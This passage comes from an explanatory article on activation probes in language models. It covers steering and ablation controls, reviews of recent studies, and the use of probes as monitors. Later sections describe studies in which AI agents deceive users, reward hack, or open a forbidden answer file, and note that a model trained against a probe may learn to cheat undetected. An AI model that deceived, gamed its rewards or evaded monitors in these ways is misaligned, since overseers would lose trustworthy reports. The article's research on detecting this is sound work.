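| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The nonlinear method did best in every model but BERT. Linear validation probes gave similar results, so the advantage doesn't come just from using one nonlinear probe to evaluate another. But both kinds of probe may miss something the model uses, and the study covers only two grammatical properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since used the same scores with a new intervention method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

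More complete interventions generally had larger effects on the choice of verb. With the gradient methods, however, the effects were largest at doses above the most reliable one, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had dropped. Canby and colleagues suggest using validation probes to choose the dose. In the running example, the researcher could check that steering changes her false-answer score but not the scores for prompt length and topic. If she instead chose the dose that changes the answers most, she would tend to pick one that also damages other information in the activations.

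### Random directions and other controls

The label in the running example makes damage especially hard to recognise. If steering damages the model, the model will probably give more false answers whatever direction the researcher used. She therefore needs to know the effect of an equally large change in an arbitrary direction.

For a random-direction control, the researcher draws 4,096 numbers from a normal distribution, scales the vector to length 1 and adds it at the same dose, layer and tokens as the probe direction. If false answers increase by 10 percentage points with the probe direction and by 9 with random ones, most of the effect isn't specific to the probe.

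One random direction isn't enough as a control, because some have larger effects than others. A researcher can compute a p-value the same way as for randomised networks, using random directions in place of the networks. The p-value can only reach 0.05 with at least 19 random directions.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with any given direction, so it hardly moves the activation along the directions that the model uses most. The probe direction may move the activation more along those directions simply because activations vary a lot along the probe direction. A stricter control uses directions for unrelated concepts, such as sentiment or formality, fitted to the same kind of data by the same method. If those raise the rate of false answers just as much, the effect isn't specific to false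 answers.

The control is even weaker for ablation. Removing a random direction from a 4,096-dimensional activation typically removes only about 1/4,096 of its squared length, which may be much less than removing the probe direction does. Ablating the same number of directions can therefore change the activation by different amounts. A researcher could scale the random changes to match, or choose control directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe direction.

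Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, showed that ablation can also badly understate a feature's role in a model's behaviour. They used models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which the correct answer depends on exactly two known features. Removing either feature with INLP left most models' accuracy almost unchanged. They then removed information about the correct answer itself. In one RoBERTa model, a probe's accuracy for the correct answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points from 80%. In another, the model's own accuracy fell by 16.5 points.

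The first model surely uses information about the correct answer, even though removing the directions INLP found had no effect. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the activations held redundant information that INLP failed to remove. Removing a few random directions had no effect either, so the usual comparison with random directions couldn't reveal the problem. Later components can also compensate for an ablation, which is the hydra effect described earlier. When ablation has no effect, the researcher should at least check whether a new probe can still recover the label at that layer and later ones.

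Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the directions that INLP had selected and deleting the rest. Accuracy generally recovered faster than when they kept random directions, although the advantage was small for one of the two features. Results with random directions varied widely. Keeping as few as three could restore the original accuracy or leave it far lower, which is another reason to draw many random directions rather than one.

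Testing several doses helps separate a specific effect from damage to the model. If the direction affects false answers as the researcher expects, a small positive dose should raise their rate, a somewhat larger one should raise it further, and a negative dose should lower it. Damage tends to raise the rate at both positive and negative doses. A drop at a negative dose is particularly good evidence of a specific effect, because damaging a model rarely makes it more accurate.

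She should compare the doses with the normal range of u·h. If the average of u·h differs by 4 between prompts with false and true answers, a dose of 4 moves a typical activation from one group's average to the other's. A dose of 100 shows how the later layers respond to an activation unlike any they have probably processed before. Even a dose within the normal range can create an unusual combination of values, because steering changes the value along one direction but not along the directions correlated with it.

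Finally, the steered model's output has to remain coherent. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that high doses can degrade text and that on some inputs steering often has little effect, or the opposite of the intended one. The researcher should read a sample of the answers, count how many don't address the question, and test the steered model on unrelated tasks. She shouldn't count incoherent answers as false, because she would then mistake damage to the model for dishonesty.

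### An interval for the effect

An estimated causal effect needs a confidence interval, just as an AUROC does. For each of her 40 test scenarios, the researcher computes the share of the five paraphrases that the model answers falsely when she steers along the probe direction. She then subtracts the average share under random directions at the same dose. This gives one difference per scenario, so she doesn't treat the paraphrases as independent.

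Suppose the average difference is 4 percentage points and the standard deviation across scenarios is 15. The standard error is 15 / √40 ≈ 2.4 points, and the 95% interval is

4 ± 1.96 × 2.4 ≈ −0.6 to 8.6 points

Resampling the 40 differences with the bootstrap would give a similar range.

The interval includes zero, so the experiment hasn't shown that the probe direction does more than random ones. The data are also compatible with 8 extra false answers per 100, so the experiment hasn't shown that the effect is small, and it would be a mistake to report that "steering had no effect".

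To show that an effect is small, she has to say beforehand what counts as small. Suppose she decides that anything between −3 and 3 points would be too little to matter. She can then claim a small effect only if the whole interval lies within that margin. The table keeps the standard deviation at 15 points:

| Scenarios | Average difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | −0.6 to 8.6 | Neither an effect nor a small effect shown |
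| 400 | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 | Effect shown, possibly small |
| 400 | 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Any effect is small |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Effect shown, and it is small |

If she chose the margin after seeing the results, she could set it at 9 points and call the first result small. She should base the margin on the study's purpose. A 3-point effect might be too small for someone who wants to use steering to prevent false answers but still matter to someone studying the model's mechanism.

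The interval describes the average over scenarios like hers at one dose, and leaves out uncertainty from drawing only a few random directions. If she tried ten doses on these 40 scenarios and reported the best, the estimate would be too high, just as it is when choosing the best of many layers, so she should choose the dose on other scenarios. She should also look at the individual differences, because an average of 4 points could come from a modest increase everywhere or from large increases in some scenarios and decreases in others.

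## What have studies found that measured both prediction and causation?

Probes that predict well don't always have a clear causal effect. In one recent study, steering along probes with an AUROC above 0.9 often changed a model's answers, but in another, probes above 0.98 had almost no effect. Probe quality can't explain that difference, which probably depends more on how hard the researchers pushed the activations and what their labels described.

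### Removing properties of words from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared prediction and causation in BERT. For six properties of words, they trained linear probes on the last layer's activations, used INLP to remove the information such probes could find, and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

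| Property | Share of most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Fine part of speech | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Coarse part of speech | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
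| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The probe for phrase starts is 26 points more accurate than always guessing the more common label, yet BERT predicts words just as well after that information is removed. Removing coarse parts of speech lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions, so the final step of word prediction seems to depend on them. The result for syntactic roles is much less informative, because INLP removed nearly the whole space and removing that many random directions lowered accuracy almost as much.

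Elazar and colleagues found practically no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance for word prediction. But with only six properties, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so they would have missed all but a very strong relationship. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure here. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, for example, but always guessing the most common label is already right 86% of the time. If we instead rank the properties by how far the probe beats that guess, the correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. That is still not significant, and INLP tended to remove more directions for properties with more labels, which could itself enlarge the drop, so neither correlation is conclusive.

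The effects also depended on the layer. In a second version of the experiment, BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context. Removing information about coarse parts of speech hurt its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract that information accurately only towards the last layers. Removing information about phrase boundaries hurt most in the middle layers, so BERT may have finished using it by the last layer.

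In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained several kinds of probe to distinguish true statements from false ones in Llama models. They then moved the activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model would treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. The difference of class means classified about as well as the other probes, including logistic regression, but its direction had more influence on the model's answers. So probes with similar accuracy can differ in causal effect even when the model and label are the same. One possible reason is that logistic regression puts weight on entries without signal, as in the example by Haufe and colleagues, so part of the shift is wasted on those entries.

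### Predicting an answer before the reasoning

The best recent example of prediction and causation agreeing is in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). They tested whether models settle on an answer before writing a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes the answer. They gave five Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. They took activations at the last token before the reasoning, and the probe direction was the difference between the mean when the model went on to answer "yes" and the mean when it went on to answer "no".

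The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest for logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which makes sense because reasoning generally improved accuracy most on that task. Cox and colleagues report no intervals for these scores. With 500 test questions split evenly between the two answers, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.74 for the lowest score and 0.93 to 0.97 for a score of 0.95. The difference between tasks is therefore much larger than sampling error.

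The probe seems to track what the model will answer rather than what is true. Gemma 2 2B answered 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe that detected only real anachronisms would have made the wrong prediction every time the model was wrong. The study has no text classifier for comparison, so we can't rule out that the probe is detecting words that lead the model to its answer.

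To test causation, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered the model towards the other answer at every token it generated. This often flipped the answer. In every combination of model and task, it did so more often than steering with random perpendicular vectors of the same length. The gap was largest for the two biggest models, mainly because the random vectors affected them less.

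On a yes-or-no question, a model too damaged to reason will guess, and about half of its guesses will differ from its original answer. The flip rate for random directions did level off near 50% at high doses. The results are therefore persuasive only when the probe direction flips clearly more than half of the answers, or flips many at a dose where random directions flip few.

The steering also began only after the token that supplied the probe's training data and continued through the final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards writing "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the direction influences the answer, not that they changed a decision made before the reasoning. They did find separate support for an early decision when they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations.

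They also argue that general damage doesn't explain the flipped answers, because some models invented coherent reasons for the wrong answer. One steered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they had a language model judge the reasoning behind flipped answers, and in a random sample of 200 verdicts, the conclusion followed from false premises in 47 cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow in 40, and the reasoning had both faults in 108. Damage could well have contributed to many of those 108 flips.

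The same method failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering had hardly more effect than random directions did on any task.

### Wrong answers to medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a model would answer a medical question wrongly, much like the researcher in the running example. They tested three medical models and one general model, each on about 21,000 questions from four datasets. Their probe was a logistic regression on the activations of the hidden units in one feed-forward block, recorded as the model began its answer.

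The bootstrap intervals are only 0.011 to 0.014 wide because there are so many questions. But the main scores appear to pool the four datasets, which differ greatly in difficulty. BioMistral was wrong on 61% of the questions in one and 4.5% in another. A classifier given only the dataset each question came from would therefore do surprisingly well. The table compares the pooled scores with those of a slightly different version of the probe within the two exam-question datasets.

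| Model | Probe AUROC, pooled (95% interval) | Ranking by dataset alone | Probe AUROC within each exam dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 (0.803–0.814) | 0.72 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 (0.790–0.803) | 0.77 | 0.58 and 0.56 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 (0.760–0.774) | 0.76 | 0.55 and 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 (0.857–0.868) | 0.67 | 0.85 and 0.78 |

For PMC-LLaMA, the probe predicts hardly better than the dataset label alone, and within the exam datasets it is close to chance. Vankadaru and colleagues don't raise this problem. Their intervals correctly show that another large sample with the same mix of datasets would give almost the same score, but most of that score may come from differences between datasets. If the probe's direction mainly encodes the type of question, steering along it can't be expected to correct answers. The Llama probe is a better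 test because it also works within datasets.

Steering had very little effect in any of the models. Changing the selected units moved the output by 0.012 on average, and changing random units moved it by 0.008, a difference of 0.004 (interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers in the held-out questions, so those tests had little statistical power.

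Random units are an odd control here because a probe on 500 of them in BioMistral scored 0.807, practically the same as the best probe. Steering random units may therefore have changed the same signal, so comparing against them could hide a real effect. A hidden effect is less likely because stronger steering didn't make the answers noticeably more or less accurate, although the study tested only a limited range of doses at a single layer.

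### Hazards in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether interventions could make a model flag medical emergencies it had missed. Their 400 cases included 144 that physicians had labelled as hazards. A logistic probe on Qwen 2.5 7B detected these hazards with an AUROC of 0.982 (0.968 to 0.993), but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of them.

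Basu and colleagues subtract the share of hazards flagged, 45%, from the AUROC, 98%, and describe the result as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But an AUROC isn't a share of hazards caught. They also identified flagged hazards by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the share flagged to 73%.

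The source of the cases could also explain part of the probe's score, but not all of it. A single physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real patient messages. Ranking the cases by source alone would give an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's AUROC is 0.982, which means it misranks about 660 of the 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a non-hazard. Even if all these errors were among the 11,232 pairs whose two cases share a source, the probe would still rank 94% of those pairs correctly. The wording of the cases is a likelier explanation, since the AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer.

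One of the four interventions used Steerling-8B, a model that routes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts, which a researcher can set by hand. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions called features. The other two added the difference between Qwen's mean activations for hazards it caught and for hazards it missed.

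| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost | Random control (corrected, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Autoencoder features in Qwen, layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Difference direction in Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None |
| Difference direction in Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | At strength 5: 3, 9 |

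The concept intervention was no better than random. The autoencoder result is suspicious because even changing random features changed no verdicts, while a small push along a random direction changed 14. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers made up for the change. The edit may also have been too small.

At strength 1, the difference direction corrected five missed hazards and lost five that the model had caught, about the same as a random direction. At strength 10, it corrected 19 and lost four, but the study included no random control at that strength and reported results only for the hazards. Steering that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would also correct missed hazards, but it would cause false alarms among the 256 harmless cases.

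More importantly, this direction differs from the one that separates hazards from harmless cases, with a cosine similarity of only 0.50 between them. The study therefore shows that some attempts to correct the model worked poorly, but it doesn't show how the probe's own direction affects the model.

### Probes during training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, steered along the probe's own direction. The experiments cover six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. From the first of these points, step 1,000, a logistic probe could almost perfectly detect the variable that each task depended on, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the data used to develop the probe and 0.98 on test data.

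For each of the 48 combinations of model and training step, Xun pushed the activations along the probe direction and along random directions, and measured how much each push changed the right answer's lead over its closest rival. In 43 of them, the probe direction's effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative. If no probe direction had a specific effect, we would still expect about two results outside that range, and five or more would occur about 7% of the time. All four negative results came early in training, which is weak evidence of a real effect.

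Many of these null results are unsurprising because the models couldn't yet do the tasks, and changing a variable can't improve an answer that doesn't depend on it. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own scores for the right answer had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. It is more surprising that steering had no clear effect on the 2.8-billion-parameter model at the end of training, when that model had an AUROC of 0.97 on the tasks.

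Even there, the push may have been too small. Its length was 1 at every training step, but in the largest model, the typical size of the activations' component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. The push therefore went from 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. No push of this length changed the answer's lead by more than 0.016 logits in any combination, which would turn an even choice between two answers into odds of about 50.4 to 49.6. Xun reports that pushes of other lengths had no effect either, but doesn't state those lengths.

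### A direction and its features

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), removing the probe direction changed some of the model's answers, but the features most similar to that direction accounted for only part of the effect. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and had it label statements as true or false. At layer 20, the probe direction for whether a statement was actually true had an AUROC of 0.98, reported without an interval. Projecting out this direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

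They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to find out which features carried this effect, removing 16 at a time:

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that rank high on both alignment with the probe and influence on the output | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the 16 most aligned features has little more than a third of the effect of removing the whole direction, even though it changes the activations more than removing the 16 features in the row above. Tiwari and colleagues measured influence on the output with gradients. They also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active a feature is and how aligned it is. Removing those changed 17.6% of answers in a similar test. The probe therefore contained useful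 information about which features matter, but its weights alone identified them poorly.

It is less clear whether the model uses this direction to decide if a statement is true. Before the intervention, it answered "true" to 710 of 800 statements, whether or not they were true. Removing the 16 features in the second row changed 86 of those answers to "false" and only 4 of the 90 "false" answers to "true". There were more "true" answers to change, but they were also more likely to change (12% compared with 4%). This looks more like a general shift towards "false" than a loss of information about the facts. Setting a component to 0 when its average is far from 0 can cause such a shift. The study also removed only random features, not a random direction to compare with the 18.1%.

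### What might explain the differences

The most plausible explanation for the mixed results is the strength of the intervention. Cox and colleagues got large effects, but their smallest push was twice the difference between the class means, and their largest was 20 times the difference. They didn't test a push equal to the difference, which would have been the most natural choice. Basu and colleagues found no benefit at low strength and some at high strength, while Xun used pushes that were small by the end of training and found no effect. Jayabahu's game with secret bits left a similar doubt about weak pushes. If strength is the explanation, the null results show only that small pushes don't work, and the positive results may depend on activations far outside the normal range.

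Whether steering works probably also depends on the label the probe predicts. A probe that predicts a "yes" answer gives a direction towards "yes", so steering has an obvious target, which a probe that predicts wrong answers doesn't provide. In the study by Vankadaru and colleagues, a probe could succeed by detecting that a question is difficult, but making the activations look as if the question were easy wouldn't supply the missing medical knowledge. The right option also varies between questions, so steering towards one option can't make all the answers correct. This doesn't explain Xun's results, because those tasks had a specific answer to steer towards.

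Marks and Tegmark showed that the method for finding a direction can matter even when the label is the same. Cox and colleagues used the difference of means and found effects, while Xun used logistic regression and found none. However, Vankadaru and colleagues also tried the difference of means, without success. Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of their main experiments because its weights depended too much on the penalty. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting they tried, but when they compared the top 30 features without a penalty to the top 30 with the strongest penalty, only 7% of the features on either list were on both.

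Cox et al. and Vankadaru et al. may have missed some effects because they intervened mainly at the layers where their probes scored best. In BERT, the layers where parts of speech were easiest to decode weren't always those where removing that information did the most harm, so the best layer for a probe may be a poor one for steering.

Model size explains little so far. Xun found mostly null results at every size. The failure on GPT-OSS 20B could be due to its size, but that model also differs from the others in how its developers trained it to reason.

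The studies don't allow a ranking of these explanations, because no two studies differ in only one respect. Their effect sizes aren't comparable either, because they measured different outcomes (flipped answers, corrected hazards and changes in logits), and Cox and colleagues steered only on questions the model had answered correctly. The 2026 studies steered along a probe direction or removed it, but none did both with the same direction, so they can't show whether a direction that is sufficient for a behaviour is also necessary for it. Only Vankadaru and colleagues give intervals for both the AUROC and the difference between steering and its control.

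All five studies from 2026 are preprints or workshop papers on open models of at most 20 billion parameters, and in each, the same people designed the experiment and interpreted the result. Xun fixed the analysis in advance, which is a strength, but is the only author and had not yet released the code. The null results call for as much caution as the positive ones. The table gives the main result of each study, with a separate row for GPT-OSS 20B.

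| Study | Model | Label | Probe score (95% interval) | Intervention | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | BERT | Coarse part of speech; start of a phrase | Accuracy 92%; 85% (no intervals) | Removal with INLP | Same number of random directions | Word prediction down 32 points (control: 4); no loss |
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama models | Whether a statement is true | Similar for different probes | Moving activations along each direction | Directions from other probes | Larger for the difference of means |
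| Cox and colleagues | Five models, 1.5B to 9B | The model's own answer | AUROC 0.69 to 1.00 (no intervals) | Steering at every generated token | Random perpendicular directions | Often flips answers, always more than the control |
| Cox and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | The model's own answer | AUROC above 0.9 on one task of four (no intervals) | Steering at every generated token | Random perpendicular directions | Hardly more than the control |
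| Vankadaru and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 8B | Whether the model's answer is wrong | AUROC 0.77 to 0.86 (about ±0.006) | Steering selected units | Random units | 0.004 more than the control (−0.0002 to 0.0096) |
| Basu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Whether a case is a hazard | AUROC 0.982 (0.968 to 0.993) | Steering along a different direction from the probe's | Random direction, at lower strengths only | 19 of 79 missed hazards corrected, 4 of 65 caught ones lost |
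| Xun | Six Pythia models, eight training steps | A variable the task depends on | AUROC at least 0.98 on test data (no intervals) | Steering along the probe direction | Random directions of equal length | No clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Whether a statement is true | AUROC 0.98 (no interval) | Removal of the probe direction | Random features, but no random direction | 18.1% of answers changed |

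## When is predictive evidence enough?

Predictive evidence can be enough for monitoring a language model, just as a barometer can help a sailor decide whether to stay in port without influencing the weather. A monitor computes a probe's score for each exchange, then lets the exchange through, blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. Because the monitor never changes the activations, only the probability of bad behaviour at a given score matters. In each of the three toy networks with identical undisturbed data, a monitor on h₂ would be perfect, even in the network where h₂ has no effect on the output.

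This argument assumes that the correlation will last. A barometer in a pressurised aircraft cabin no longer forecasts anything, and a correlation with no causal basis may likewise break when the prompts, the training or the model change. Suppose that Y = 1 is the bad output and that, on new prompts, h₁ and h₂ become independent bits instead of copies of the same one:

| Network | Bad outputs that a monitor on h₂ catches | Harmless outputs that it flags |
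|---|---|---|
| Y = h₁ | 50% | 50% |
| Y = h₂ | 100% | 0% |
| Y = h₁ OR h₂ | 67% | 0% |

A causal basis helps but doesn't guarantee a reliable monitor. Where h₂ isn't a cause, the monitor now does no better than chance. In the OR network h₂ is a cause, but the monitor still misses a third of the bad outputs because h₁ can produce them alone.

Whether h₂ causes the bad output may matter more if developers train the model to keep the probe's score low. In the first network, training could set h₂ to 0 without changing the bad output. In the second, setting h₂ to 0 would also stop the bad output, unless training gave the network another way to produce it.

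### How well probes survive a change

Kumar (2026), a single-author preprint titled *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models. The probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on clean data, but changing the writing style reduced those on the 27-billion-parameter model to chance, according to Jayabahu's summary. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles the probes had never seen. So the training data had been too narrow, and it could be fixed without knowing what the probed directions cause.

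Google DeepMind had a different problem with probes for cyberattack requests, some of which failed on long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both short prompts and prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, probably because the attack was such a small part of a long prompt. One probe that took maximum scores over tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The probe they selected averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. These failures came from how the probes combined tokens, so testing whether a direction is causal wouldn't have revealed them.

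A pooled score can also hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for deception probes on two Llama models. On responses where the model deceived without an explicit instruction to do so, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model and detector version. Those responses made up 9% of the deceptive ones for the smaller model and 4% for the larger, so they barely affected the pooled score.

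Other results are more encouraging. The same study found that refitting the probe after training the model further made no meaningful difference. *Legible Failures* (2026) compared probes with the model's own confidence as ways to detect when a model mixes up information in its prompt. With new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference, a fixed probe kept an average advantage of 0.100 (interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two changes at once, it kept an advantage in five of six models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes trained on synthetic text generalised well to real data, although the same researchers report false alarms on sentences such as one about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit.

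Scores may not be comparable between differently trained models, though. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), the Qwen model that exploited its environment most, in 45% of its actions, was trained on a mixture of data. A different Qwen model had the highest average reward-hacking activation.

These results show that correlations often fail to hold, but they don't show that a causal basis would have prevented this, because none of them compares probes with a demonstrated causal effect to probes without one.

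### Strategic deception and reward hacking

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, is an influential earlier case. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes these probes as strong and often better than black-box methods, which don't use activations.

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists the work among several cases in which probes detected something that only accompanies deception. The probes in this work detected scenarios related to deception, while those in other studies detected negation, writing style or the probability of the text. A monitor with this fault may flag a conversation about fraud in which the model is honest.

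*Did you lie?* (2026) retested the Apollo design and found that it tended to be more accurate on more capable models. But the study trained a new probe for every model, including each fine-tuned version, so it doesn't show whether a fixed probe would stay accurate after a model update.

The same questions arise for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task through a shortcut that the developers didn't intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) computes the probe direction as a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire tested three large open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the chain of thought. It has a commercial interest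 in these claims because it sells interpretability tools, including tools for monitoring.

Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate the direction most, to show what it means. One is about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another is about an AI that hid information to cheat at a mapping task. Both suggest a link to gaming a metric, but the model is only reading about cheating, so the direction might detect the topic rather than the model's own behaviour. Better evidence would come from testing the direction on transcripts that only discuss cheating and on transcripts where the model cheats without mentioning it.

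In November 2026, Goodfire used probes in training. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models solving maths puzzles had access to an answer file they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, but Goodfire says that penalising the probe's signal sharply reduces such cheating. Goodfire has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

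This experiment changes the model's training rather than its activations on a fixed input, so it doesn't show that the probe direction causes cheating. A falling probe score wouldn't show that the cheating had stopped either, because the model might have learned to cheat without triggering the probe. Here, a log of opened files would show whether the model still cheats, but many kinds of misbehaviour leave no such record.

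A probe may add little where a simple check exists. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment posted on a forum, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with a planted bug in the reward checker. The probes detected the hacking almost perfectly, but so did checks such as string matching.

### Why AUROC is the wrong figure for a monitor

A monitor runs at one threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all of them, including thresholds with far too many false alarms to be usable. Two probes can both have an AUROC of 0.9 and be very different as monitors:

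- Probe A ranks 80% of bad cases above every harmless case and the other 20% at random. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches about 80% of bad cases.
- Probe B ranks every bad case above 90% of harmless cases but below the other 10%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches none.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, provide a real example. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for instance with an instruction from a supposed authority. A language-model judge compared what each agent told the user with what it had done. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a second model and trained probes on that model's activations. For explicit false claims, the AUROC was 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative transcripts from Gemini agents:

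| False-alarm rate per harmless turn | False claims detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

Even the 18.9% estimate is rough, because it comes from only 37 cases and its Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 34%. The false-alarm rates are also measured per turn, while detection is measured per transcript. The agents averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% of harmless transcripts.

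AUROC also ignores how rare the bad cases are. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad cases, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and screens 100,000 exchanges, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad:

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of cases that are bad, the share of real alarms is

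dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

With the same monitor, this share depends heavily on π:

| Share of cases that are bad | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

At least half of all attempts in Goodfire's benchmarks involved reward hacking, which puts the benchmarks in or above the first row. A probe could score very well on them and still produce mostly false alarms where hacking is rare.

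### Estimating false alarms and choosing a threshold

If 1 case in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. Showing that a monitor achieves this takes thousands of harmless cases. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 300 independent harmless cases still allows a rate of 3/300 = 1%, the rate that made 92% of alarms false. Lowering the upper bound to 0.09% requires zero false alarms in about 3,300 such cases.

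The running example falls far short of this. With only 20 independent harmless scenarios, even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 15%. Her test set is large enough to estimate AUROC roughly, but too small to show whether the probe would work as a monitor.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measures false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts and reports a Wilson upper bound on their rate. It describes its detection bounds as conditional on the data and attack procedure, "not deployment guarantees", and the same caution applies to its false-alarm bound.

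To choose a threshold, a researcher needs harmless cases that she doesn't also use for testing. If she sets the threshold to flag 1% of the test cases, the measured false-alarm rate will be 1% by construction. The bootstrap for the detection rate then has an extra step at the beginning:

1. Draw harmless calibration scenarios with replacement and find the threshold that flags 1% of them.
2. Draw bad and harmless test scenarios with replacement.
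3. Apply the threshold, and save the share of bad cases caught and the share of harmless cases flagged.
4. Repeat these steps and take the percentile interval for each share.

If she has already fixed the threshold for deployment, she should skip step 1. The interval then describes that particular monitor. If she includes step 1, the interval also reflects how much the threshold would vary with other calibration data.

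That variation can be large, because a threshold for 1% depends on a few extreme scores. The table shows how far the true false-alarm rate could be from the target if the calibration cases are independent:

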